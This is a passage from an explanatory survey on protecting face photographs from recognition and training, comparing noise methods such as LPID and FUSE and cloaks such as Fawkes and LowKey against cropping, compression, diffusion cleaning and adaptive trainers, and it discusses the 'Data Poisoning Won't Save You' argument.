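Cropping removes the noise outside the face. If Alice's face fills a square 100 pixels wide in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the crop keeps 10,000 of the 50,176 pixels, or about 20%. The noise inside the crop is as strong as before, but the program designed it to work together with the noise in the other 80%.

Resizing removes fine detail. In the four-pixel example, Alice's pattern (+2, −2, +2, −2) changed her first training photograph from 120, 121, 119, 117 to 122, 119, 121, 115. Halving the picture by averaging neighbouring pixels turns both versions into 120.5, 118, so the noise disappears. A coarser pattern, (+2, +2, −2, −2), would survive as (+2, −2).

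JPEG, the usual format for photographs online, also loses fine detail. It stores each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern, generally more roughly for the fine ones. If a fine pattern has a strength of 3 in Alice's original and her noise raises it to 9, rounding to the nearest multiple of 20 gives 0 either way. The rounding is rougher at lower quality settings. Oh and colleagues put the settings that websites apply to uploads at about 70 to 85 out of 100.

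### Noise computed through the crop

Oh and colleagues designed LPID (Localized, Pipeline-coupled Identity Defense) to survive cropping and resizing. It changes the double minimisation of the original 2021 method in two places:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_i L\big(f'_{\theta}(T(x_i+m_i\odot\delta_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

The mask *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 inside the box around the face and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the noise stays inside the box. *T* crops the image to the box and resizes the crop to 224 pixels. Only this resized crop is passed to the surrogate, so the search does not favour patterns that *T* would erase, because they cannot lower the loss.

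For their main test, the researchers took faces between 50 and 200 pixels wide, showing 25 people from CASIA-WebFace, and pasted them at random positions onto background scenes. They trained a network from scratch on four-fifths of each person's pictures and tested how accurately it identified the people in clean versions of the rest. The table gives this accuracy, so lower figures mean better protection. Random guessing would be 4% accurate.

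| Noise | Where it was added | Cropped, resized to 224 | Cropped, resized to 112 | JPEG (quality 85), cropped, resized to 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 75.3% | 72.8% | 72.1% |
| Original (2021) | Whole picture | 70.1% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Original (2021) | Face only | 24.4% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| REM | Whole picture | 74.8% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| REM | Face only | 36.9% | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Segue | Whole picture | 72.1% | 72.1% | 71.5% |
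| LPID | Face only | 4.9% | 6.8% | 20.8% |

**At 112 pixels, a common input size for face recognition, the original noise reduced accuracy only from 72.8% to 70.1%, while LPID reduced it to 6.8%.** Restricting the older noise to the face helped, but REM lost all that benefit when the faces shrank from 224 to 112 pixels. Segue, which no longer had the correct label for each person, gave practically no protection.

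Faulty copies of the older methods could have produced the same pattern, but the original noise and REM both worked well in Oh and colleagues' test on full-size faces, where LPID held accuracy to 1.6%. Cropping and resizing therefore explain why those two methods failed. TUE and LSP failed even at full size, so the test cannot show whether faulty copies or cropping and resizing caused their failure. The full-size test also used 50 people instead of 25, but that can hardly explain why accuracy with the original noise was 7% with full-size faces and 70% with cropped and resized ones.

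Oh and colleagues attribute LPID's success to the coarseness of its noise. Fine patterns have a high spatial frequency (they alternate many times across the picture), and a small picture has too few pixels to show them. The researchers found that 93% of the noise's energy (the sum of its squared changes) lay at frequencies low enough to survive resizing when the noise was computed through the crop and resize, compared with 33% when it was computed directly on the pixels. In another test with 50 people, restricting the noise to the face lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 25.4%, and computing it through the crop and resize lowered accuracy to 2.3%.

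The protection still worked when the trainer used other types of network (4.4% to 9.1% accuracy) or blurred the resized faces (6.9%). JPEG compression at quality 85 weakened it more, tripling the accuracy to 20.8%. Quality 85 is at the mild end of the range that websites apply, and Oh and colleagues give no figure for quality 70.

### Which limits matter in practice

The artificial look of the pasted scenes is probably the least important limitation, because LPID also worked on ordinary CASIA-WebFace portraits, where it held accuracy to 6.3%, compared with 35.7% for the original noise. A bigger concern is that the test apparently cropped each face to exactly the box for which LPID had computed the noise. A real detector may choose a slightly different box, and many systems then rotate the face.

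The faces were also small. A face in a phone close-up can be 1,000 pixels wide, and shrinking it to 112 pixels removes far more detail than shrinking a 224-pixel face to the same size. LowKey's cloaks protected large photographs less well than small ones, so LPID should also be tested on large faces.

Oh and colleagues also added noise to every training picture of all 25 people, whereas nearly everyone in a scraped collection would be unprotected. They tested only whether the network could identify the people it had trained on, not whether it could match faces by their embeddings. They also seem to have computed the noise for all 25 people together, so that each person's cue differed from the others', which strangers posting their photographs separately could not do.

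The least realistic assumption is that the trainer has no pretrained model, since most operators buy or download one. Li and colleagues had shown that a pretrained network can learn a good deal from protected pictures. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, traced much of the problem to the network's early layers. They loaded a pretrained network, kept its first two blocks of layers fixed and trained the rest on protected CIFAR-10 pictures. With the original noise, this network reached 64.9% accuracy, compared with 18.5% for one trained from scratch. With AR, a method that builds its noise from repeating local patterns, the pretrained network reached 79.3% and the one trained from scratch 13.9%. When they fixed the last two blocks instead, accuracy with AR noise was only 12.4%.

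They argue that a pretrained network's early layers have already learned the shapes and textures of natural pictures, so those layers pass these on and filter out noise that looks like neither. They propose noise that imitates natural features to get past those layers, but they tested it on objects, not faces. LPID's noise is coarser than older kinds, which might help it get through, but Oh and colleagues did not test it against a pretrained network.

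### Compression and greyscale as countermeasures

A trainer can also compress pictures on purpose. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, argued that practical countermeasures to this kind of noise exist. They tested simple operations, such as JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale, against 12 protection methods. On average, these operations restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 82%.

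Converting an image to greyscale weakens protective noise because much of the noise is in the colours. The usual conversion adds 30% of a pixel's red value, 59% of its green and 11% of its blue. If the noise raises red by 8 and lowers green by 4, the grey value changes by 2.40 − 2.36 = 0.04, which rounds to zero. A network can still recognise most things without colour.

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* treats the original 2021 noise as coarse, and so better countered by greyscale conversion than by JPEG compression, whereas Oh and colleagues describe the same kind of noise as fine. Both could be right about their own pictures, because a blotch 8 pixels wide covers a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture but less than 4% of the width of a 224-pixel face. Results on CIFAR-10's small pictures of animals and vehicles are therefore a poor guide to how well noise on a portrait will survive resizing.

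In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to make noise that works at every level of detail. While training their noise generator, they removed a random band of frequencies at each step, so the remaining bands had to mislead the network without it. They tested the noise with JPEG compression and a filter that removes fine detail, using CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Noise | JPEG quality 90 | 70 | 50 | 10 |
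|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 82.2% |
| Original (2021) | 25.5% | 62.0% | 69.1% | 81.9% |
| LSP | 57.5% | 68.2% | 76.6% | 82.0% |
| FUSE | 11.0% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 54.6% |

FUSE was clearly the best of these, but Cai and colleagues exaggerate when they say it kept accuracy near the level of guessing across a wide range of qualities. At quality 10, it prevented less than half of the learning. That setting visibly damages photographs, but they remain useful for training, since a network trained on unprotected photographs at the same quality reached 82% accuracy.

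Designers can allow for compression in advance, much as LPID allows for cropping. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports that JPEG at quality 75 raised accuracy on protected pictures by an average of 38% across four methods, while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed stable. Simulating JPEG during the search for the noise made the paper's own method much more resistant. The same step might reduce LPID's losses, but it would leave still fewer patterns to choose from.

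Cloaks have the same weakness, because a site may recompress a cloaked portrait before anyone copies it. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) found that JPEG compression and random noise clearly weakened both Fawkes and OPOM. *AEGIS* (2025), which protects three-dimensional face avatars, reports a much broader test of 49 treatments, including simulated social media compression and neural networks that restore damaged faces. On average, recognition software still verified 0.44% of avatars with the stronger version of the protection and 4.83% with a less visible version. A full sequence of cleaning steps raised the rate for the less visible version to 15.0%.

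### Changing the pictures during training

People training a network often vary their pictures at random, usually to make the network more reliable rather than to defeat protection. Cai and colleagues tested three common variations on CIFAR-10. With the original noise, blanking out part of each picture raised accuracy from 10.2% to 20.6%, pasting in part of another picture raised it to 26.2%, and blending pairs of pictures raised it to 32.8%. Adversarial training again raised accuracy the most, to about 85%.

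The treatments ranked differently against One-Pixel Shortcut, which changes a single pixel. Pasting in part of another picture raised accuracy from 15.6% to 76.4%, perhaps because the pasted part often covered the pixel, but with adversarial training it was only 11.1%. A protection that withstands one treatment may fail against another. The trainer can try several treatments and keep whichever works best, while the photo owner has to choose her noise before posting. Some countermeasures already combine treatments. According to Meerza and colleagues, UEraser uses random variations together with adversarial training.

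### Cleaning with generative models

More elaborate countermeasures rebuild the picture. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. A trainer can add enough random noise to a protected picture to hide the protective pattern, then use the model to remove all the noise. The model restores what pictures normally contain, which includes faces but not protective patterns. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a cleaner of this type, DiffPure, on pictures of 100 people from CASIA-WebFace. A network trained on their clean pictures reached 87.8% accuracy.

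| Noise | Not cleaned | DiffPure | BridgePure, 500 pairs | BridgePure, 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2021) | 1.7% | 86.5% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| LSP | 2.3% | 78.0% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| TAP | 3.2% | 79.6% | 82.5% | 87.5% |

TAP adds noise that makes a surrogate model misclassify each picture. DiffPure removed most of the protection in all three cases, although it was not designed to counter these methods. Its diffusion model was trained on CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs, so a company would not need the victims' own clean pictures to remove the protection.

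BridgePure, which Wang, Lu and colleagues built, requires more because it learns from pairs of pictures with and without the protection. Someone can make these pairs by running a public protection tool on clean photographs from a similar source. With 4,000 pairs, BridgePure restored accuracy almost completely against all three methods. In a test with 100 kinds of objects, 500 pairs weakened the protection more than adding 4,000 clean pictures to the training set did, so the clean pictures in the pairs are not the main reason it works. The researchers chose the best of several settings for both cleaners, so the table is closer to a worst case for the photo owner than to an average one.

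Some noise is harder to remove. Cai and colleagues tried D-VAE, which compresses each picture into a short code to separate the noise from the content. On CIFAR-10, it restored accuracy to 91.4% with the original noise but only to 12.2% with FUSE. They did not test FUSE on faces or against a diffusion model. A photo owner might use a method designed with diffusion cleaning in mind, such as the one in *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025), but she cannot know which cleaning method a company will use.

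### What a fair test needs

Designers of protection have often assumed conditions that favour it, such as a trainer who uses the posted file unchanged, has only protected pictures and starts from an untrained network. Critics' tests have sometimes favoured the trainer instead. In the *BridgePure* comparison on CIFAR-10, a diffusion cleaner called AVATAR restored accuracy to between 88% and 91%, but its model had been trained on the 50,000 clean originals of the protected pictures. Anyone who had those originals could train on them directly and reach 94%. DiffPure's results on faces are more worrying because its model was trained on a different collection, although CelebA may well include some of the same celebrities.

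Protection can differ between studies even before the pictures are cropped or cleaned. LSP held accuracy to 2.3% in the *BridgePure* test but left it at 68.3% in Oh and colleagues' full-size control, with faces from the same collection. The number of people, the size of the pictures or details of the software could explain the gap. A test of cropping or cleaning therefore has to show first that the noise works without that treatment, as Oh and colleagues did for the original method and REM. It should also apply the same treatment to pictures without noise. At JPEG quality 10, for instance, models trained on those pictures lose accuracy too, and attributing that loss to the noise would overstate the protection.

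Zhang and colleagues grade tests by what happens to the protected picture. The easiest tests use a fixed system, harder ones add routine processing such as compression and resizing, and the hardest include someone trying to remove the protection. For faces, the routine processing should include recompression at several qualities and a real detector with alignment. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that alignment alone could halve a standard cloak's protection. A test should also include a pretrained extractor, many unprotected people in the training set, and searches for people who were not in that set.

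No protection is likely to hold under every combination of these conditions, and a single accuracy figure doesn't measure how much work the trainer had to do. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much extra data, computing and other resources a trainer needs to get a usable model from protected pictures. By that standard, noise offers almost no protection if it disappears when a website saves the picture as a JPEG, but it at least makes the pictures more expensive to use if a company has to run a diffusion model on every one to remove it.

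## Whether protection can outlast better models

A company that keeps a copied photograph can try new software on it for years. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that this makes protection by cloaking temporary at best. "Data poisoning" is the security term for corrupting data that someone else will train on, and the researchers tested it with Fawkes and LowKey. Their argument has four premises:

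1. Once someone has copied a photograph, its owner cannot change the copy.
2. The trainer chooses a model after the owner has chosen the alteration, and can choose again later.
3. Some model, either adapted to the protection tool or simply newer, will recognise the face despite the alteration.
4. Faces change slowly, so the old photograph will still identify its owner when that model arrives.

If all four are true, the protection will stop working while the photograph is still useful to the trainer, who needs to succeed only once. The argument does not establish when this will happen.

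Two kinds of trainer may overcome the protection. An adaptive trainer knows the protection tool and trains a model to resist it. A trainer that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call "oblivious" need not know that the tool exists, and later applies a newer model to photographs already collected.

### One round or many

Security researchers often describe a conflict as a game, which fixes who moves when and what counts as winning. Tests of cloaks had usually followed a game with one round:

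1. The owner alters her pictures and posts them.
2. The trainer collects them, with her name, and builds a recognition system.
3. The system receives an unaltered picture of her.
4. She wins if the system misidentifies her and the alterations were small enough.

The trainer has only one attempt in this game, although real companies keep collecting pictures and updating their models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore defined a game with many rounds. In round *i* the owner posts a new batch of pictures, *D*<sub>i</sub>, altered with whatever tool she prefers by then, and the trainer builds the system

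$$f_i=T_i(D_1\cup D_2\cup\dots\cup D_i)$$

*T*<sub>i</sub> is the best training method the trainer has in round *i*. The method can improve each round, but the pictures in *D*<sub>1</sub> keep the cloaks they had in round 1.

Suppose Alice posts portraits with cloak A in 2024, and they fool the company's model. In 2026 the company adopts a model that cloak A does not fool. Alice switches to cloak B, which works against the new model. The company can discard her later portraits and match her street photograph against the ones from 2024.

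Radiya-Dixit and colleagues deny that an arms race between image alteration and face recognition is possible. In an arms race, each side can recover by improving its methods, but a better way of altering images cannot protect photos that have already been collected.

Alice also knows less than the company does. The company can download a public protection tool and study what it does, but its own model is secret, so Alice may never find out whether her cloak worked.

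### Adapting a model to the cloaks

The researchers used over 50,000 pictures of the 530 celebrities in FaceScrub. They put 70% of each person's pictures in the reference database and used the rest as queries. The system answered each query with the name on the nearest stored picture. The researchers altered all the stored pictures of one person at a time, using the tool's strongest setting, and averaged the results over 20 people.

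With a standard extractor trained on CASIA-WebFace, the system misidentified 8% of queries for unprotected people and between 55% and 77% for protected people, depending on the tool. The cloaks therefore worked well against a trainer who did nothing to counter them.

To adapt the extractor, the researchers used the public tools to alter pictures of 265 of the 530 people: all 265 with the original Fawkes (version 0.3), 150 with LowKey and 50 with the updated Fawkes 1.0. They then trained the extractor to assign each person's altered and unaltered pictures to the same name, and tested it on protected people from outside this group. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall* gives the resulting error as 5% to 8% for protected and unprotected people alike, so the cloaks no longer had any effect. The same extractor also resisted the cloaks on a second collection, with 150 celebrities.

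This took only 500 training steps of 32 pictures each. The extractor needed less training because the Fawkes team had already trained it to tolerate small perturbations. The task is also easier than ordinary adversarial training, because once a photograph has been copied, its cloak cannot change in response to the model.

Models might even adapt by accident. Some people forget to alter a picture, or a friend posts an unaltered one, so a scraped training set may contain both cloaked and uncloaked pictures of the same person. A network trained to match them would learn to ignore the cloak.

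### Detecting altered pictures

An adaptive trainer can also detect and remove altered pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector on pictures of 25 people and tested it on pictures of 20 others. For both LowKey and the strongest setting of Fawkes, it found 99.8% of the altered pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were altered.

A detector trained on images altered with one tool did not always work on images altered with the other. The detector trained on Fawkes images found 99.8% of LowKey images, but the one trained on LowKey images found only 43.9% of Fawkes images.

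The test used equal numbers of altered and unaltered pictures, which makes the detector's alerts look more reliable than they would be if altered pictures were rare. If only 1,000 pictures in a million were altered, a detector with the same error rates would find 998 of them and wrongly flag about 2,000 others, so two-thirds of its alerts would be false. Someone training a model would lose little by discarding those 2,000 pictures. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that police might target people for using a protection tool, in which case false alerts would matter a great deal to the people flagged.

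### Waiting for a newer model

To simulate a trainer who waits for better models, the researchers ran the same altered pictures through extractors that nobody had adapted to the tools. Fawkes 0.3 substantially raised the error on only one extractor, its CASIA-WebFace surrogate. Fawkes 1.0 caused a 100% error rate on its surrogate and worked on several older extractors, but failed against MagFace, a newer face recognition model.

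LowKey also worked against MagFace. According to the researchers, it failed against a version of CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, that they had trained further on faces. This training initially removed most of CLIP's resistance to the cloaks, so they averaged the weights of the original and face-trained versions, giving the face-trained one 60% of the total. The combined model had an error rate of about 8% on ordinary pictures and 16% on pictures protected with LowKey. "Failed" slightly overstates the result, since LowKey doubled the error rate, but the model still identified protected people 84% of the time.

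The release dates make these results weaker evidence than they first appear that cloaks become less effective over time. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. Fawkes 0.3 failed against extractors older than itself. The cloaks clearly failed against models that their designers had not used as surrogates, but those models were not necessarily newer than the cloaks.

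A separate experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of object pictures, measures the effect of time more directly. The researchers altered pictures to fool four models available in 2015, then tested them on later models. The table gives the share of pictures that some of these models labelled correctly.

| Model | Date | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
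| ResNeXt-101 | November 2016 | 79% | 15% |
| Dual Path Network | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SK-ResNeXt-50 | March 2019 | 79% | 29% |
| ECA-ResNet-101 | October 2019 | 81% | 34% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The alterations lost much of their effect within five years, though not steadily. The 2018 model was less affected by them than either of the 2019 models, so a trainer might do better to keep several models than to use only the latest. Even in 2020, the alterations lowered the best model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

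Updating the tool did not restore protection. When half of a person's stored pictures had cloaks from Fawkes 0.3 and half from Fawkes 1.0, the recognition error on the newer tool's own surrogate model was 6%, compared with 100% when all of them had the newer cloaks. The system needs only one usable reference image near the query, and the older half contained many. This is the clearest evidence for the argument about the many-round game, because the person updated her tool, as an arms race would require, and it did not help her.

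### How far the premises hold

The first premise concerns what the owner can do to a copy, but a regulator can sometimes order its deletion. If a company had to delete scraped photographs after two years, and a cloak lasted three, the company would have none left to process when the better model arrived. Waiting would also fail for a company that had kept only embeddings from an old extractor. It could not recompute them with a new one without the photographs, so Alice's entry would stay in the wrong place. Clearview, however, keeps the pictures and has resisted most deletion orders. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation rather than technical protection, but a legal limit on how long companies may keep pictures would make a temporary cloak considerably more useful.

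The third premise is a prediction. No one has proved that every cloak must eventually fail, but there is good reason to expect it. The owner wants her friends to recognise her, so the altered picture has to keep a lot of information about her face, and a better model may learn to use it. The chance that a cloak has been defeated also grows with each new generation of models. If each generation had an independent one-in-five chance of defeating a particular cloak, the cloak would have only an 11% chance of surviving ten.

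Replacing the face could avoid this problem, because the picture would then contain much less information that later models could use to identify the owner. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* proposes a replacement face similar enough for friends to recognise the person with help from hair, clothes and setting. Its designers argue that improvements in face recognition cannot undo this protection. They may be too confident, since any likeness that helps friends could also help a future model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues exclude face replacement from their argument.

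Cloaking programs might defeat the adaptive trainer if each person's copy used a secret random setting to produce a different style of cloak. Alice's cloaks might then still work against a model trained to ignore Bob's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that this could work in principle, but say that existing tools did not do it and that designing one that did was an open problem. They add that it would not stop a waiting trainer, because that trainer does not study the cloaks.

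Another objection is that companies will not adapt to the small minority of people who cloak their pictures, particularly if a more robust model is worse at recognising everyone else. The researchers answered this by building a system that first runs MagFace, which identified 96.6% of ordinary pictures correctly. If the similarity to the nearest stored picture is too low, the system then runs the robust model. They set the threshold so that fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures needed both models. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and kept most of the robust model's resistance to cloaks.

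This works because Fawkes and LowKey usually move an embedding far from every real face. When the system receives the street photograph of Alice, her own entry is too far away and nobody else's is close enough to give a confident match. To get around the check, Bob would have to alter his own stored pictures to resemble Alice's real face, and the system would then confidently identify her as Bob. The company could respond by checking whether the matching picture had been altered and, if so, running the robust model anyway. Alice and Bob would then have to evade this second check as well, again without knowing in advance what it would detect.

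A separate system for the small minority who cloak their photos is therefore fairly cheap, and a trainer who can wait does not need one. Companies replace their models to improve accuracy for everyone, and a new model may defeat old cloaks as a side effect.

The fourth premise is strong for adults but weaker for young children. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite earlier research in which software reliably recognised people at 30 from pictures taken at 20. A cloak on a five-year-old's portrait, however, may only need to work until the child has changed too much for the portrait to be a good reference. None of these experiments measured how long that takes, and better models may also get better at matching faces across ages. If parents post new pictures every year, a company could also track the child's face through a series of small changes instead of one large one.

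### What the Fawkes team conceded

Emily Wenger, who co-created Fawkes, accepts much of this argument. In a 2021 survey, she and her colleagues found that no existing tool gave lasting protection against improving systems, and that a trainer who kept adapting might always win, or win eventually. In her doctoral thesis, *Reclaiming Data Agency in the Age of Ubiquitous Machine Learning* (2023), she adds that a company can try as often as it likes to break the protection on a stored photograph, and wins whether this takes a month or a year.

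The thesis also describes what seems to be a real case of adaptation. About six months after the team published the Fawkes code, other researchers told them that it no longer worked against Microsoft's Azure service. The team confirmed this and later inferred, without an admission from Microsoft, that the company had used the public code to train its model against the cloaks. Cloaks that the team computed with a private extractor still worked.

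That last result shows that resistance to one version of a tool need not extend to others, which gives some support to keeping the randomness secret. But this secrecy does not offer much to the public. If the team had let anyone use the private extractor through a website, Microsoft could have uploaded pictures and trained on the results, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with the public tools.

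Wenger gives two reasons for continuing to use such tools. They can make unwanted recognition harder, as many security measures do, so that attackers look for easier victims. They were also meant only to help until better technical and legal protections exist. Ben Zhao, another member of the Fawkes team, had been more optimistic. He told his university department's news service, UChicago CS, that countermeasures might work in the short term but that tools like Fawkes would remain important in the long run.

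The argument from cost depends on how large the cost is, and Wenger admits nobody had estimated it. She suggests that an extra $25 per user might change a company's calculations. But a company would mostly pay to adapt its model once per protection tool, not once per person. If adapting to Fawkes cost $10,000, that would be two cents for each of the 500,000 downloads Fawkes had by April 2021. The cost of cleaning each picture with a diffusion model, by contrast, grows with the number of protected pictures. A bulk scraper also takes everyone's pictures, unlike a burglar, who chooses between houses.

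A temporary tool can still help someone whose need is temporary, if they would have posted the pictures anyway. But some people post pictures only because they trust the tool, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that these people end up with less privacy than before, though they do not estimate how many there are. According to ICLR Blogposts, reviewers of their paper were reluctant to accept that its conclusion was final. The blog post recommends a technical stopgap until legislation catches up.

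### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests mostly confirm that the older tools are unreliable, but they do not all point to better models as the reason.

*Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) tested three tools on Amazon's and Face++'s face recognition services: Fawkes at its middle setting, OPOM, and AMT-GAN, which adds digital make-up. Most of the altered pictures still matched their originals. The researchers attribute this to updates that fixed the services' weaknesses, which is plausible given what happened with Azure. But they could not run the old versions for comparison, and they were arguing for their own replacement method.

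*AuraMask* (2026) tested Fawkes and LowKey alongside new Instagram-like filters that visibly change a photograph. The table gives the share of altered pictures that a model still matched to their originals, so lower figures mean better protection.

| Alteration | ArcFace | VGGFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LowKey | 97.4% | 97.0% | 47.0% |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 86.4% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
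| AuraMask, black-and-white filter | 1.1% | 7.7% | 9.6% |

All three models use designs older than Fawkes and LowKey, so progress in face recognition cannot easily explain why those two tools did so badly. Matching a picture to its own original is an unusually hard test for a cloak. When the researchers compared different pictures of the same person instead, LowKey did about as well as the new filters. Picture size may also matter. These pictures were 224 pixels wide, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had found that LowKey worked best at 112. The new filters were trained against two of the three models in the table, and their results do not show how well they would work against later models.

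A trainer can also defeat cloaks without a new model, by adding each picture the system recognises to its reference database. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*. In their first experiment, the database held one altered picture of a randomly chosen celebrity, and the system used a MagFace extractor to search for that person among unaltered pictures. When LowKey had altered the picture, the system recognised about 9% of the person's pictures in the first search. The trainer added those to the database and searched again until no more turned up, by which point the system had recognised 98.7%. With Fawkes, the share rose from about 39% to 98.9%.

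Fawkes had failed against MagFace in 2021, but in the first round here it kept more than half of the pictures from being recognised. This database held only one picture of the person, while the 2021 database held most of the person's pictures, so the system had fewer chances of a match. The later rounds depended on unaltered pictures entering the database, and they assume a trainer determined to find one particular person.

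Fan and colleagues also tested tools that alter the picture being searched for. With Clip2Protect, which adds digital make-up, the share of pictures the system recognised rose from 34% at the start to 98% by the end, because the altered pictures resembled one another. Using a different stranger's face to guide each alteration reduced the final figure to 83%. Their own tool, DivTrackee, also penalises any resemblance to the person's earlier altered pictures. It made people considerably harder to track, but a trainer could still generate examples with the tool and adapt to them.

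The best recent cloaks, such as Protego and the FaceCloak masks of Yahn and colleagues, avoid some of these weaknesses, but researchers tested them only on extractors that already existed when the masks were made. Testing them against someone who saves the pictures and waits for a better model would mean keeping the altered pictures and trying them again on models released years later.

### Whether the argument covers unlearnable examples

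Unlearnable noise also has to keep working against methods that trainers adopt later. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can change the pictures after release. *ARMOR* (2025) describes a cycle of countermeasures and repairs, but each repair helps only pictures that people have not yet posted.

Pretrained models have made this noise less effective, much as newer extractors did with cloaks. Li and colleagues designed BAIT to withstand pretrained models, but in a test with 100 kinds of objects, the models still reached 21% to 28% accuracy, depending on the network, compared with 1% for guessing. An owner who had used the original 2021 noise could not add BAIT to copies a company already held.

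Trainers' attempts to adapt have not always succeeded, however. In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021), a network learned to name ten people from CASIA-WebFace. Adversarial training on their protected pictures reached 40.8% accuracy, compared with 81.3% on clean ones. The newer noise in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples* held adversarial training to 74.5%, 21.5 points below ordinary training on the original pictures. Both results cover only adversarial training, and a trainer can try other countermeasures for as long as the pictures exist.

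If a cloak fails in 2030, though, a company can connect Alice's name to her face from then on. If unlearnable noise fails that year, the company gains only a few more training pictures among millions, and Alice has still kept her face out of every model trained before then. The company also has less reason to return to her old pictures, because it can easily use other people's instead.

The fourth premise, however, matters less for unlearnable examples. A picture of Alice at 20 is still useful for training a network on faces when she is 60, even if it no longer helps to identify her. The argument therefore applies to unlearnable examples too, perhaps for longer than it applies to cloaks, but each owner has much less at stake.

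### Disguises reverse the order of moves

Someone who wears patterned glasses or make-up in front of a camera chooses the disguise after the operator has installed a model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that this favours the wearer. If the operator changes the model, the wearer can change disguise before going out again, and the old disguise's failure does not affect the new one.

This advantage is partly theoretical, because she rarely knows which model the camera uses or whether it recognised her. Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested their face patterns with 20 people and 1,120 photographs, which is far more feedback than someone walking through a station would get.

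Who moves first depends on when the operator runs the search. Someone who alters a picture and posts it online has committed to the alteration before the search, even if the picture later serves as the query, as in the tests of Clip2Protect. The same can happen with a disguise if the operator keeps the street recording and searches it again with a better model two years later, because the wearer can no longer change what she wore.

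## Photographs that stay unprotected

A cloak protects only the picture that contains it. Even if no future model could defeat the cloak, Alice would have to add it to nearly every picture that a company could connect with her name, and she does not control many of those pictures.

A scraper may have copied a person's old posts years before she heard of cloaking. Her friends may also tag her in their albums, her employer may put her portrait on its staff page, and a local newspaper may print her picture with a caption. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that such pictures weaken Fawkes, their cloaking tool, and advised people to remove name tags and use their legal rights to have pictures taken down. Removing a tag may not be enough, because someone who compares lists of friends can sometimes work out who the unnamed person is.

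People have even less control over their passport and driving-licence photographs. When Wenger and colleagues wrote their survey in 2021, the FBI's face recognition database covered nearly 200 million US residents, because many states had given the bureau access to licence photographs.

### What one clean picture does

In the earlier example, Alice cloaked her only portrait, which moved it to (−0.6, 0.8), and the system no longer matched it to the street photograph at (0.95, 0.31). Suppose that her employer's website also has an ordinary portrait of her, with the embedding (0.9, −0.44). The distances from the street photograph are now

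- to the employer's portrait: √((0.95 − 0.9)² + (0.31 + 0.44)²) ≈ 0.75
- to Bob's reference image: 1.17, as before
- to Alice's cloaked portrait: 1.63, as before

The employer's portrait is the nearest, so the system returns "Alice". Its squared distance is about 0.57, well below the cut-off of 1.1, so the threshold does not prevent the match. Alice could post a thousand more cloaked portraits near (−0.6, 0.8) without changing the result.

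*FoggySight* tested what happens when a person controls only some of her pictures. When all of a person's pictures in the database were altered, that person appeared among the 100 nearest matches in only about 10% of searches. The rate rose sharply when only three-quarters were altered. Cloaking most of a person's pictures, even perfectly, therefore protects her much less than the proportion suggests.

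### Why Fawkes seemed to tolerate clean pictures

Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes could still protect people when half of their pictures were unaltered, while Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unaltered picture greatly reduced protection. These two well-known results appear to contradict each other, but the tests differed in several ways.

| | Shan and colleagues | Radiya-Dixit and colleagues |
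|---|---|---|
| How the system named a face | A last layer trained on a list of people | The name on the nearest stored picture |
| Clean pictures of the person | Up to half | One |
| Decoy identity | Yes | No |
| Result | Over 80% protection | Protection greatly reduced |

The decoy identity explains much of the difference. Without a decoy, protection in the Fawkes test fell below 39% once more than 15% of the person's pictures were unaltered. Both teams therefore found that a few unaltered pictures seriously weaken protection for a person who acts alone.

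A decoy identity is a second account that the photo owner runs under another name, with pictures of someone else. The pictures can come from a friend, a public source or an image generator. Fawkes alters them so that their embeddings are close to those of the owner's real face.

If Alice runs a decoy account called Eve, the company has clean pictures labelled "Alice" and altered pictures labelled "Eve" in the same small area of the map. To tell the two names apart, a classifier must draw a border through that area, so a street photograph of Alice may fall on Eve's side. In the tests, a decoy kept protection above 87% as long as less than 31% of the owner's pictures were clean.

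That figure applies when Alice knows which extractor the company uses. When Shan and colleagues computed decoys to work on four possible extractors at once, average protection was lower, though above 65%, for the same share of clean pictures.

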